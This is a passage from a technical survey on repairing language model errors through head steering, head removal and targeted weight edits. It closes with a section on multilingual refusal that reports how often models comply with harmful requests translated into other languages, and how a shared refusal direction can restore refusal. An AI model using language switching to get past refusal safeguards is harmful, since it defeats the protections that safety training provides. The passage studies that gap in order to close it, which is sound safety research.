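The idea of steering selected heads goes back to *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), which aimed to make the models LLaMA, Alpaca and Vicuna more truthful. It adds a direction to each chosen head's output instead of multiplying it. The method starts from questions paired with answers marked true or false. For each head, one trains a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the head's output at the last token whether the answer is true. The heads whose probes do best on validation examples are the ones to steer. Apart from how one normalises the strength $\alpha$, the shift is

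$$z_h' = z_h + \alpha\,\big(\bar z_h^{\text{true}} - \bar z_h^{\text{false}}\big),$$

where $z_h$ is the output of head $h$ and the bars mark its averages over true and false answers.

A probe shows only correlation, and the method gave uneven results when researchers later used it as a baseline for answering multiple-choice questions. In Miao, Cho and Ungar's *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026), Mistral 7B scored 27.6% on mathematics questions with the intervention and 44.9% with ordinary prompting that included examples. *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a tiny gain for Gemma-2-9B on a general knowledge test, but a fall from 57.5% to 37.5% for Llama-3.1-8B on medical questions. Both groups were promoting their own methods, and they tested something other than the original goal of truthful answers. Still, the results suggest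 that the method does not dependably raise accuracy.

### Removing heads that favour the wrong answer

Another approach is to leave the reliable heads alone and remove the heads that work against them. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, tried this on tasks that repeat a simple step many times, such as tracking a state through 50 actions described in words. Models make more errors as the number of steps grows, even though they write out each step. Most of these errors are of one or two types, and with 50 actions, 78.6% of them came from recalling the wrong name. Because the errors were so concentrated, Li and colleagues could study a long solution through a few single-token predictions.

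At those tokens, they set the output of one head at a time to zero in Qwen2.5-7B. Removing any one of four heads raised the right token's probability by about 0.6 on average. Three of these heads are in the first layer, so they probably change what later heads read, unlike the simple outvoting in the bracket example. Even on failed predictions, both candidates were present in two of the late heads that write the answer, with the wrong token ranked 2.5 on average and the right one 4.3.

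The repair also appears to restore the model's normal computation. After removing a faulty head, Li and colleagues again identified the 15 heads that contributed most to the now-correct answers. Fourteen of them were also among the top 15 for answers that had been correct from the start.

The best head to remove varies with the text, so they built a system that chooses while the model writes:

1. Compute the entropy of the next-token probabilities, $H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$, which is high when the model is uncertain. Intervene only if it exceeds a fixed threshold.
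2. Have a small language model, trained for this purpose, read the text so far and pick three heads from a list of eight to ten.
3. Remove each of the three separately and take the majority answer.

The average accuracies over seven tasks were:

| Model | Unrepaired | With the entropy trigger | With error positions given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.7% | 48.5% | 61.3% |
| Phi-3 | 32.2% | 37.1% | 41.7% |
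| Llama 3 8B | 37.5% | 43.9% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.5% | 82.1% | 86.1% |

The last column requires knowing where the model will go wrong, so it shows how much the removals could achieve with a perfect detector. For Qwen2.5, the entropy trigger captured about a third of that gain. Picking heads at random did worse than using the trained selector. Banning the model's first choice of token and sampling another also did worse, and it substantially lowered accuracy on two of the three tasks reported. On the two tasks that Li and colleagues kept out of the selector's training, the gain still averaged about four points across the four models, though each task had only 100 problems.

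Llama 3 scored 0% on multi-digit multiplication, even when the system had the location of every error. The model probably lacks a working mechanism for this task.

Removing a head can also change how the remaining heads behave. In six Pythia models, *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed useful heads that retrieve earlier words. Heads that normally suppress copying then suppressed it less, which made up for part of the loss. The responses of the other heads offset about 80% of the remaining loss in the model with 410 million parameters, but only about 9% in the model with 12 billion. If the same holds for faulty heads, removing one from a small model may change the output much less than the head's own contribution suggests.

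Ren and colleagues removed a fixed set of heads to reduce confident errors, wrong answers that a model gives a probability of at least 0.5. They multiplied each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1, then trained the gates to reproduce the model's own answers, pushing them towards 0 in one round and towards 1 in another. They counted a head as supporting a kind of answer if its gate stayed open in both rounds. They listed the heads that support confident errors and those that don't support confident right answers, and removed the same six to eight highest-scoring heads for every question.

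Removing these heads mainly improved calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. For Llama-3.1-8B on medical questions, the average gap between the two was 3.7 percentage points, compared with 5.6 for temperature scaling, a standard method that adjusts confidence without changing the answers. Accuracy hardly changed, staying within three points of the accuracy with temperature scaling for Llama and Gemma on four tests. Removing the heads therefore mostly made the models less sure of their wrong answers and seldom corrected them.

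Removing every head that supports confident errors cut Llama's accuracy on the general-knowledge test to 20.4%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Many of these heads must therefore also be needed for right answers. Li and colleagues saw the same overlap among late heads, where six of the ten that contributed most to writing wrong answers were also among the top ten for right ones.

Ren and colleagues' random control is hard to interpret. Removing random heads left accuracy at 21.1%, a surprisingly large drop if only six to eight of Llama's 1,024 heads were removed. The random sets may have been the same size as one of the larger sets in the comparison, in which case they don't show that the final choice of heads was better than chance.

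### Correctness that can be read but not steered

If a model's heads indicate whether its reasoning is on track, pushing them towards "on track" might improve the reasoning. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* with a game in which the player combines some of six given numbers to reach a target. With the numbers 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and a target of 425, multiplying 6 by 75 leads to a dead end, while multiplying 10 by 50 and subtracting 75 reaches the target. They trained a 3-million-parameter model to write out each move and go back after a dead end. It solved about 71% of problems.

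Given one successful and one failed solution, a linear probe reading the model's activations near the end of each picked out the successful one about 94% of the time. Nwadike and colleagues derived one steering vector from the probe's weights and another from the difference between the average activations on successful and failed solutions. They trained a third directly to make a correct final answer more probable.

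None of them gave a consistent gain on 256 new problems:

| Direction added to attention heads | Answers corrected | Answers broken |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages (most corrections) | 5 | 4 |
| Trained vector (most corrections) | 5 | 3 |
| Probe weights, all 22 heads | 3 | 7 |

At its usual failure rate, the model would have got about 74 of these problems wrong, so even five corrections is very few. Changing the number of heads, the strength or the sign of the direction didn't help, and neither did steering MLPs or the residual stream. Steering at more points in each solution changed more answers, but mostly for the worse. The vectors did affect other things, such as how long the solutions were and how often the model backtracked.

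The trained vector's training didn't match its test, which weakens what seems the most telling failure. Nwadike and colleagues trained the vector to raise the probability of a right final answer after a solution the model had already written, even if that solution had failed. In the test, the model wrote a new solution with the vector added, but the training hadn't rewarded better intermediate steps. The model was also tiny and may have been unable to solve the problems it failed. Cai and colleagues improved reasoning in much larger models with fixed vectors, but they trained those vectors to imitate a model that already reasoned better.

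Information about correctness can be useful without steering the model's computation. Miao and colleagues trained a probe on 8,000 to 10,000 labelled multiple-choice questions. The probe uses the model's activations for each answer option to predict how far that option's probability is from the ideal value, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. They then adjusted the probabilities by the predicted amounts. Accuracy on a reading test rose from 61.4% to 74.9% for Mistral 7B, and on a broad knowledge test from 61.3% to 64.2%. Training on thousands of labelled answers probably accounts for some of the gain. The probe also had an easier job than the model has in the number game, because it only had to choose among existing answers rather than come up with the right move.

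### Why tasks with one right token respond better

When only one next token is correct, researchers can score each attention head by how strongly it favours that token, and test each multiplier immediately. In open-ended reasoning, several next tokens may be equally good, and the model may have to generate hundreds more before researchers can tell whether a choice was a mistake.

Multiplying a head's output strengthens whatever that head computed for the current prompt, so the same multiplier can favour three brackets in one line and four in the next. A correctness vector, by contrast, is the same for every problem and can't specify whether to multiply 6 by 75 or 10 by 50. It helps only if a later part of the model can turn a general signal of correctness into the specific step required.

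Small changes in per-step accuracy also have large effects on long solutions. If a model has an independent 98% chance of getting each of 50 steps right, it gets the whole solution right about 36% of the time. A repair that raises per-step accuracy to 99% increases this to about 61%, while one that lowers it to 97% reduces it to about 22%. An intervention applied at every step must therefore do almost no harm to the steps that were already right. Li and colleagues' method limits this risk by acting only when the model is uncertain, and it treats each error as a choice of one token.

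### Choosing heads for long outputs

Length alone doesn't prevent steering. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, chose heads by their effect on whole responses. They worked with pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as a request for an answer in prose or in verse. Let $p$ be the prose prompt, $r$ the model's response to it, and $r'$ its response to the verse prompt. They patch the output of one head from the verse run ($z'$) into the prose run and compute

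$$\log \pi(r' \mid p,\, z\leftarrow z') - \log \pi(r \mid p,\, z\leftarrow z'),$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to the entire response. A high value means that the head does much to turn prose into verse. They then steer the highest-scoring heads together.

They tested this on three models with 10 to 14 billion parameters and three goals: making the model refuse harmless requests, flatter the user less, or write verse. A response counted as a success only if a judge model gave it top marks for the intended change, relevance and fluency. Steering heads chosen by patching gave an average success rate of 40%, as did steering those chosen by the faster attribution patching. The rate was 34% for heads chosen with the probes from *Inference-Time Intervention*, 27% for random heads, and 26% for heads chosen by the effect of removing them. As in the bracket study, the heads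 a model relies on were not necessarily the best ones to steer.

These averages include many settings that were too weak or too strong. With a good setting, steering at most 5% of the heads succeeded at least 80% of the time in all but one combination of model and goal. These results don't always show that the choice of heads matters. Steering a random 3% of heads could also reduce flattery in Qwen with 100% success, and steering every head worked just as well on some models and tasks.

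Each of the three goals can be met by many different answers. Many poems would count as verse, for example, and the same adjustment helps from the first line to the last. This makes the goals easier to achieve than a long calculation, where each step needs a different correction.

The results also depended on how closely the test resembled the prompts used to choose the heads and build the vectors. On other datasets, success rates were 40% to 80% for refusal, 20% to 80% for verse, and only 10% to 30% for reducing flattery, which even random heads had achieved on the original prompts.

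## Editing only the weights of the chosen mechanism

Most of the repairs so far need extra code each time the model runs, and a copy of the model without this code fails as before. Changing the weights makes the repair part of the model. Some of these repairs can be converted exactly into weight changes. For instance, multiplying an attention head's output by 1.5 has the same effect as multiplying its output weights by 1.5, and adding a steering vector at every token is equivalent to adding a constant term to the layer. Back-patching has no equivalent weight change because it runs some layers twice. A permanent edit affects every input, including those that didn't need a repair.

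Most research on weight editing has aimed instead to write a new fact into a model, often one that contradicts what the model learned. The best-known methods are ROME, which changes one MLP block, and MEMIT, which spreads the change over several. Both search for an MLP output that makes the model give the new answer, even if the model would never produce that output without the edit. In a repair, the model already produces the right internal result in other cases, and the edit makes it produce that result in the failing case too.

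### Rewriting a rule with a rank-one edit

An image classifier that recognises vehicles on ordinary roads may fail when snow covers the road. In an early example of this kind of repair, *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021) changed one layer of such a classifier so that it treated snowy roads like ordinary roads. They built on a method for image generators that models a layer as a memory, in which each input vector (the key) retrieves an output vector (the value).

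1. Take one image of a police van on a road, and make a copy with the texture of snow pasted over the road.
2. Run the classifier on both. At the position of the road, record what enters the layer for the snowy copy, $k^*$, and what leaves the layer for the original, $v^*$.
3. Change the layer's weights so that $k^*$ now retrieves $v^*$.

This is activation patching made permanent, with the original image as donor and the snowy copy as recipient. For a linear layer with weights $W$ and a single key, the change that disturbs other keys least is

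$$W' = W + \frac{(v^*-Wk^*)\,(C^{-1}k^*)^{\top}}{k^{*\top}C^{-1}k^*},\qquad C=\sum_k kk^{\top},$$

where the sum runs over a sample of other keys. The added matrix is a column times a row, which makes it a rank-one edit: it responds to one direction in the input and writes one direction to the output. Multiplying $W'$ by $k^*$ gives exactly $v^*$. Any other key $k$ receives the same correction, multiplied by $k^{*\top}C^{-1}k\,/\,k^{*\top}C^{-1}k^*$. If $C$ is the identity matrix and all keys have length 1, a key perpendicular to $k^*$ keeps its old value, and a key with a cosine similarity of 0.6 to $k^*$ receives 60% of the correction. Real layers are not linear and a road covers many positions, so Santurkar and colleagues fixed the row in a similar way and found the column by optimisation.

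The edited classifier made fewer errors on real photographs of several kinds of vehicle in snow, although the only example used for the edit was an artificial picture of a police van. Fine-tuning on the same example did not help. Judging by the formula, the edit should also affect other snowy scenes, such as ski slopes. Accuracy on the 246 test images that contained snow fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, which is three fewer correct classifications.

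In a larger test, they automatically altered features in many images, for example by giving vehicles wooden wheels. They counted only images that the classifier had recognised before the alteration, so a working mechanism existed in every case. Editing with three pairs of images from one class often cut errors in other classes by more than 20 percentage points. Fine-tuning on the same pairs reduced errors in that class but typically caused more errors than it fixed in the others.

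The method needed somewhat more data than the three pairs, because the researchers chose the layer and other settings using altered images that included the other classes. Matching the original's values across the whole image worked better than matching them only at the altered feature, perhaps because this also kept the values for the rest of the image from changing.

### Strengthening the parts that favour the right step

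A wrong solution to a word problem has no obvious feature to remap. In *Constructive Circuit Amplification*, Prakash, Ren and colleagues (2025) start from the idea that faulty components outweigh reliable ones, and look for the point in the solution where this happens.

They begin with two solutions to the same problem, one right and one wrong. One comes from greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable token, and the other from random sampling. Suppose the greedy solution is right. The researchers give the model longer and longer beginnings of the wrong solution $(y_1,y_2,\dots)$ and let it finish each one greedily. If $f$ is the final answer it reaches, the pivotal token $y_k$ is the first for which

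$$f(y_1,\dots,y_{k-1})\ \text{is right and}\ f(y_1,\dots,y_k)\ \text{is wrong}.$$

In one problem about 67 schoolchildren, the wrong solution correctly works out that 29 are boys and notes that 6 girls were absent. The model then reaches a wrong answer if it continues with "but no" and the right one if it continues with "but the". When the greedy solution is wrong, the researchers reverse the procedure and look for the token in a right solution that changes the answer from wrong to right. A simpler method takes the first token where the two solutions differ, but that difference is often trivial, such as a comma in place of a full stop.

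The second stage finds the parts that favour the right token at that point. With the model's weights frozen, each MLP neuron and each query, key or value component of an attention head gets a number $m_i$ between 0 and 1, which changes its output to

$$h_i'=(1+m_i)\,h_i .$$

At $m_i=1$ the output doubles. Training adjusts these numbers to minimise

$$\mathcal L=-\big(\text{logit}_{\text{right}}-\text{logit}_{\text{wrong}}\big)+\lambda\sum_i m_i ,$$

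where the last term keeps the number of selected parts small.

Finally, the researchers update only the weights of the selected parts, using 50 steps of gradient descent on the difference between the two logits. They keep the version that does best on validation problems. They use the doubling only to select the parts. Gradient descent can then change the weights in any direction, so "amplification" describes the selection better than the edit.

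Prakash and colleagues tested the method on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems made by varying the names and numbers in 100 templates. They compared it with the same update applied to the whole model and with LoRA, a common fine-tuning technique that trains a small addition to each weight matrix.

| Model | Unrepaired | Selected parts only | Share of parts selected | Any part | LoRA |
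|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 80.7% | 88.1% | 0.17% | 87.5% | 85.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 41.1% | 52.5% | 1.59% | 53.2% | 57.9% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 74.2% | 78.6% | 0.44% | 78.4% | 79.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.9% | 79.4% | 0.25% | 80.6% | 74.6% |

The paper's headline result, a gain of 11.4 points from changing 1.59% of the parts, comes from the smallest model, where both alternatives did better. Across the four models, an update restricted to selected parts gained about 7.2 points on average, and an unrestricted update gained about 7.5. Finding the right token mattered more than restricting the update, since the restricted update gained only 3.2 points when it used the first differing token instead.

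A small edit might still be useful if it does less damage to the model's other abilities. Prakash and colleagues tested general knowledge in the humanities and sciences, trivia, and resistance to common misconceptions. Restricting the update helped only when the tokens came from the simpler method. With those tokens, Gemma 2 9B lost 4.0 points on trivia after the unrestricted update and 0.4 after the restricted one. In the other cases, no score fell by more than 0.6 points, whether or not they had restricted the update.

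These experiments therefore support training on the decisive token more clearly than choosing which parts of the model to edit. The main comparison also lacks a control with randomly chosen parts. Every test problem came from a template that also supplied validation problems and, in most cases where the model was weak, training problems, so the gains may be smaller on new kinds of problems.

### Retraining the parts behind an error

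*RESCUE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same kind of failure by looking for parts whose removal corrects the answer, rather than parts that help. Others had already located and edited small sets of parts that control safety behaviour, and *RESCUE* extends this to mathematics and medicine.

The method works on single rows of the three weight matrices in each MLP block. A row $w$ turns the incoming vector $h$ into one number, $w^{\top}h$, and a mask can switch that number off. The steps are as follows:

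1. Collect problems that the model fails, and have a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, correct each solution with as few changes as possible. Also collect problems that the model already solves.
2. Train a mask that makes the corrected solutions more probable when it switches rows off, while preserving the solutions that were already right.
3. Refine the mask by reinforcement learning. The masked model writes four solutions to each problem, and each solution $k$ gets a reward $r_k$ for its final answer and the quality of its reasoning. Training favours masks that make the better solutions more probable, according to the score $A_k=(r_k-\bar r)/s$, where $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the four rewards.
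4. Switch rows back on if the repair works without removing them.
5. Remove the mask and fine-tune only the remaining selected rows on the corrected solutions.

The second step trains the mask on finished solutions, which don't show what the model does after its own first mistake. The third step addresses this weakness.

RESCUE thus repairs a faulty mechanism, whereas Constructive Circuit Amplification tries to strengthen one that already works. The masking stage gives the better evidence that a working mechanism already exists, because the model has to reach the answer with what remains. On a mixed set of failed school problems, switching off about 1.5% of the rows raised accuracy from 0% to 50.5% in Qwen3-8B, and from 6% to 69% in Llama-3.1-8B. Those figures include problems from the training portion of the set. The last step adds instruction from a stronger model, so any further gain may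 come from new learning.

| | Unrepaired | Rows switched off | Rows retrained | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 80% | 84% | 91% | 88% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 73% | 76% | 77% | 50% |

On a harder mathematics test, Qwen rose from 75% to 78% and Llama fell from 48% to 47%. The average over eight other benchmarks stayed at 66.6% in Qwen and fell from 62.4% to 61.3% in Llama, mostly because of a five-point loss on multi-step arithmetic. LoRA did worse than RESCUE on Llama throughout, but it also cut accuracy by 23 points on the kind of problem it was trained on, so it might have done better with a gentler setting.

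Liu and colleagues also built sets of 100 problems that all trigger the same mistake, and used some of them for a stricter control. They started from random masks of the same size and trained them the same way. Switching off the resulting rows gave average accuracies between 0% and 13.5%, compared with 90–95% for RESCUE, so it matters which rows are switched off. The control didn't cover the final step of retraining the rows, and retraining random rows might have worked too.

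Some of these repairs worked much less well when the problems were reworded, even though the numbers and logic stayed the same. In Llama, switching off the original rows still gave between 53% and 94%. In Qwen it gave only 16% to 42%, down from 76% to 94% on the original wording. When the researchers repeated the search on two of Qwen's reworded sets, the new rows gave 95% on both. If a single faulty route caused each kind of mistake, the first search should have found most of it. In Qwen, the choice of rows seems to have depended heavily on the wording.

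The medical results were similar. RESCUE raised accuracy on a set of failed medical questions from 3% to 78.5% in Qwen and from 0% to 81% in Llama. On the public benchmark that these kinds of question came from, Qwen gained one point and Llama gained none. Medical questions often depend on separate facts, so correcting one error may not help with others.

### Does finding a mechanism show where to edit it?

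In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether a fact is best edited where the model stores it, using 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. To locate each fact, they used causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They added noise to the subject of the sentence, such as "Paris", which removed the right answer. Then they restored the original MLP outputs a few layers at a time and measured how much of the answer's probability came back. Separately, they used ROME to write a false answer at each of several layers.

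Editing a fact at the layer where tracing located it worked no better than editing it at other layers. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in this model, edits were slightly less successful for facts that tracing located there ($r=-0.13$), and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

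This result looks somewhat stronger than it is, because ROME's average score exceeded 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including making a true answer more probable, which is much closer to a repair than inserting a falsehood is. Across all of these, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation.

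They suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute, which would mean that many layers could store a fact even though only some do. Tracing shows where information passes during a run, but editing requires knowing where a change will have the desired effect. The study covered short English sentences and two older models, the larger with six billion parameters.

Part of the problem may be that tracing gives unstable results. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the location of the Eiffel Tower to layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the wording of the sentence. The paper gives only a few such examples, but a method whose result can shift by eight layers when the wording changes is a poor guide to where to make a permanent edit.

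Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, questioned the reverse inference, from a successful edit to a location. They returned to Inference-Time Intervention and the 16 heads, out of 1,024, that its probes select for truthfulness. With the original steering vectors, the selected heads clearly beat random ones. Wang and Veitch then trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. In slightly simplified form, their edit changes the residual stream to

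$$r' = r+\langle a,o\rangle\,W b,$$

where $o$ contains the outputs of the layer's heads, $W$ is the matrix that writes them to the stream, and training sets the vectors $a$ and $b$. This is a rank-one change to $W$. It also works like a steering vector $Wb$ whose strength, $\langle a,o\rangle$, depends on the input.

With these trained edits, random sets of 16 heads often did as well as the selected heads, and about as well as training every layer's output matrix in the same way. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five were each enough on their own, and probes had ranked none of the five highly. The study covers one behaviour in one model, but it shows why a gain from training selected weights is weak evidence that those weights held the mechanism. Restricted and unrestricted updates gave nearly identical results in Constructive Circuit Amplification, which fits this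 pattern.

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, answered that the value of locating a fact depends on which parts of the model one locates. Methods such as causal tracing score parts by their effect on the final output, which favours parts that extract a fact and turn it into a word. Many facts share these parts. Guo and colleagues instead searched for the earlier MLP layers that look up a fact when the model reads a name. For facts about athletes, they trained probes to predict an athlete's sport from the activations and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose sharply.

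Researchers fine-tuned three models to change which sport they associated with 16 or 64 athletes, editing the same number of weights in each location they compared. When tested in a multiple-choice format that the training hadn't used, models with edited lookup layers gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than models edited in any other location. The researchers then retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. The models recovered about 20% of the old answers after edits to the lookup layers, compared with up to 63% after edits guided by causal tracing. Probing also showed that the original sport was almost intact in the early layers of the models edited using causal tracing, so those edits had mostly changed how the models output the fact.

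The two groups agree about causal tracing. Guo and colleagues found that edits guided by it often did no better than training the whole model. The groups disagree about whether a better account of the mechanism would help. The evidence that it does is strongest in the athlete experiments, although edits to most locations worked about equally well when the facts about every athlete in one sport had to change. In the experiments with more varied facts, editing the lookup layers again gave the most robust results, but retraining recovered nothing after edits to any location.

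Neither side can check its locations against a known correct answer. *LACUNA* (2026) addresses this with a test model in which the researchers decide before training where the knowledge will go. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) points out that training changes the model, so the parts that mattered beforehand may not be the ones that matter afterwards. It found that gradient-based methods were better at predicting these changes.

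### Making an edited fact usable in two-step questions

An edited model can answer a direct question about the new fact and still fail on a question that depends on it. For example, after an edit that makes the baseball player Eddie Mathews a citizen of the United Kingdom, a model gives his new citizenship correctly but may still answer "Washington D.C." when asked for the capital of his country of citizenship. In *CaKE*, Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025) trace this failure to the order of the layers.

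An edit in the early layers, as in ROME, takes effect when those layers process the name of the edited fact's subject. If a question depends on two facts and the edited one is needed second, the model works out that name only after the edited layers have run, so it uses the old fact. An edit in the late layers comes too late for a fact that is needed first. Yao and colleagues found both patterns when they varied which of the two facts they edited.

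They also tested unedited models on Biran and colleagues' two-step queries and split the failures into two groups. In one group, the model could use the intermediate name when other questions led to it. In Llama 3 8B, this name was readable at the last word in 59.8% of these failures, not far below the 67.8% for correct answers, so the signal seemed to arrive but be too weak. In the other group, the model never used the name successfully. The name was readable in only 17.7% of these cases, and on average first became readable at layer 21 of 32. Back-patching generally worked better for the first group, and copying the name forward to the last word usually worked better for the second.

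Their remedy changes the training examples, not the choice of weights. To teach a model that a person is now a Japanese citizen, they train it on plain statements of the fact and on two kinds of invented puzzle:

- One puzzle gives three people clothes of different colours and asks for the citizenship of the person in green. The model has to identify the person before it can use the new fact, which pushes the fact into later layers.
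- Another says that a book mentions Japan on page 6 and China on page 72, and asks which page mentions the person's country. Here the new fact comes first, and the model has to carry it forward to a second step.

The colours and page numbers are arbitrary, so the puzzles don't give away answers to the test questions. LoRA then trains all layers. On MQuAKE-CF, a benchmark of two- to four-step questions about edited facts, the results for two models were:

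| Method | Llama 3 8B, single steps | Llama 3 8B, whole question | Qwen2.5-7B, single steps | Qwen2.5-7B, whole question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 86.8% | 17.6% | 75.4% | 10.7% |
| MEMIT | 76.3% | 11.5% | 82.6% | 11.1% |
| LoRA on plain statements | 66.0% | 27.6% | 35.1% | 24.9% |
| CaKE | 90.6% | 57.3% | 90.6% | 61.4% |

CaKE had little effect on general abilities, lowering scores on four broad benchmarks by at most one point, while ROME lowered Qwen's scores on three of them by eight to ten points. CaKE's advantage over plain LoRA shrank from 29.7 points in the 8-billion-parameter Llama to 12.2 in the 70-billion-parameter version.

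The puzzles also give the model more varied practice at using the fact, which may be enough to explain why they work, so the comparison doesn't show that they work because they match the order of the layers. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) reports that presenting new knowledge through stories helped with every dataset and method tested. A fairer control for CaKE would use equally varied puzzles that need the edited fact at only one stage.

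Editing rules raises a similar difficulty. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced rules expressed as formulas, descriptions and worked instances. Earlier layers mattered most for formulas and descriptions, and middle layers for instances. An edit to one layer could therefore correct the statement of a rule without changing how the model applies it, although the doubts about causal tracing apply here too.

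### Damage from repeated edits

Someone who maintains a model will want to make more than one edit, and small side effects can add up. If $h^{(t)}$ is an activation after the $t$-th edit, the total change is the sum of the separate changes:

$$h^{(T)}-h^{(0)}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(h^{(t)}-h^{(t-1)}\big).$$

When edits make changes in unrelated directions, the changes partly cancel. In the worst case, they all point the same way, and the damage grows in proportion to the number of edits. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that, in practice, repeated edits also shift the main directions along which the activations vary. A later edit then acts on a model organised differently from the one the edit's designers measured.

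How soon repeated editing breaks a model depends on the editing method. In *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026), 25 successive ROME edits to GPT-J reduced both the retention of earlier edits and the protection of unrelated facts to zero. MEMIT kept both at 100% at every recorded checkpoint in the same model. The paper withdraws an earlier draft's claim that all weight editing is unstable.

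A model can score well on edited facts even when the edits have damaged its other abilities. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 edits in each of five combinations of model and method, using published settings where these existed. In three of the combinations, accuracy on the general knowledge test MMLU fell to the level of guessing, yet every edit still appeared successful and the usual check on unrelated facts showed no problem.

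Edits can harm a model without changing its MMLU score. Anand inserted passages that contradicted answers the model gave from memory, and measured how strongly it favored its own answer over the passage's. These preferences normally differ from fact to fact. After 1,000 cautious LoRA edits to Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU was the same to four decimal places, but the preferences on facts that nobody had edited varied 36% less. The model had become less able to distinguish passages it should rely on from those it shouldn't. General deterioration doesn't explain this well, because random damage that cut MMLU from 62.8% to 37.3% did less harm on Anand's measure than MEMIT, which left MMLU at 60.5%.

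Researchers have tried to confine edits to directions that the rest of the model doesn't use. A method called AlphaEdit multiplies each update $\Delta$ by a matrix $P$ that removes its effect on a set of protected keys $K_0$:

$$(W+\Delta P)K_0=WK_0\quad\text{because}\quad PK_0=0.$$

The guarantee holds only for keys in the protected directions. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) explains that these directions have to be estimated from a limited sample, so each edit slightly changes other knowledge, and the changes accumulate. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead protects the directions in which a weight matrix acts most strongly. Repeated edits gradually disrupted these directions, and general ability declined at the same time. Protecting them preserved much more of that ability in tests of up to 20,000 edits.

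Repairing failures should take fewer edits than updating facts, since one change to how a model handles snowy roads applies to every vehicle on them. Repairs can still interfere with each other. Liu and colleagues used RESCUE to repair five kinds of mathematical mistake one after another. The earlier repairs mostly survived, losing at most eight points, and Qwen's scores on both public mathematics tests ended where they had started. In Llama, however, accuracy on the harder test fell from 48% to 42% after five repairs.

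## Sending harmful requests to the refusal mechanism that works in English

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests mostly with English examples, so a model may refuse a request in English but comply with it in another language. The model may interpret the other language poorly, or it may interpret the request correctly but not detect that it is harmful. It may also detect the harm and still not refuse. Reusing the English refusal mechanism works best in the last case, because the model already detects which requests are harmful.

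Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated 572 harmful English requests into 13 other languages and counted how often three models complied. They translated the replies back into English and had a classifier decide which ones were refusals. The results for eight of the languages were:

| Model | English | German | Arabic | Chinese | Thai | Japanese | Korean | Yoruba |
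|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9% | 3.5% | 6.1% | 11.9% | 10.0% | 25.0% | 29.2% | 82.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.6% | 13.5% | 16.3% | 14.9% | 21.0% | 22.2% | 23.4% | 74.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4% | 1.4% | 3.8% | 3.1% | 4.5% | 5.4% | 7.9% | 56.6% |

Complying here means only that the model didn't refuse, and some of those replies are harmless. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026), Qwen2.5-14B failed to refuse 24% of harmful requests in Belarusian but gave harmful answers to only 16%.

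Some newer open models no longer show the gap. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) tested 200 harmful requests in 60 languages. Qwen3.5-27B gave harmful answers to at most 0.5% of them, in English or in translation. Olmo-3.1-32B gave harmful answers to 0% in English but 13.7% on average in translation. Llama-3.3-70B did worse in English (13.0%) than in translation (5.3%), so English results don't reliably show whether a model is safer in English or in translation.

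### One refusal direction for many languages

The refusal direction is the model's average activation on harmful requests minus its average on harmless ones. Wang and colleagues computed it from 128 requests of each kind, at a layer and token position they chose using separate examples. They then added it to the residual stream as a steering vector.

Adding the English vector to Gemma 2 9B cut compliance with harmful requests to 0% in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba. Vectors computed from German or Thai requests worked about as well as the English one. Wang and colleagues also found that refusal in the other languages depended on the English direction, and that the directions for different languages were roughly parallel.

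If the languages share a direction, the failure must arise before the model produces the refusal signal. Wang and colleagues point to how clearly the model separates harmful from harmless requests, which they measured with the silhouette score. The score is close to 1 for well-separated groups and close to 0 for overlapping ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, it was 0.50 for English, 0.32 for Yoruba and 0.22 for German, yet the model complied with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. Either the score is a poor measure of what matters for refusal, or weak separation is only part of the explanation.

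### What a refusal vector does inside the model

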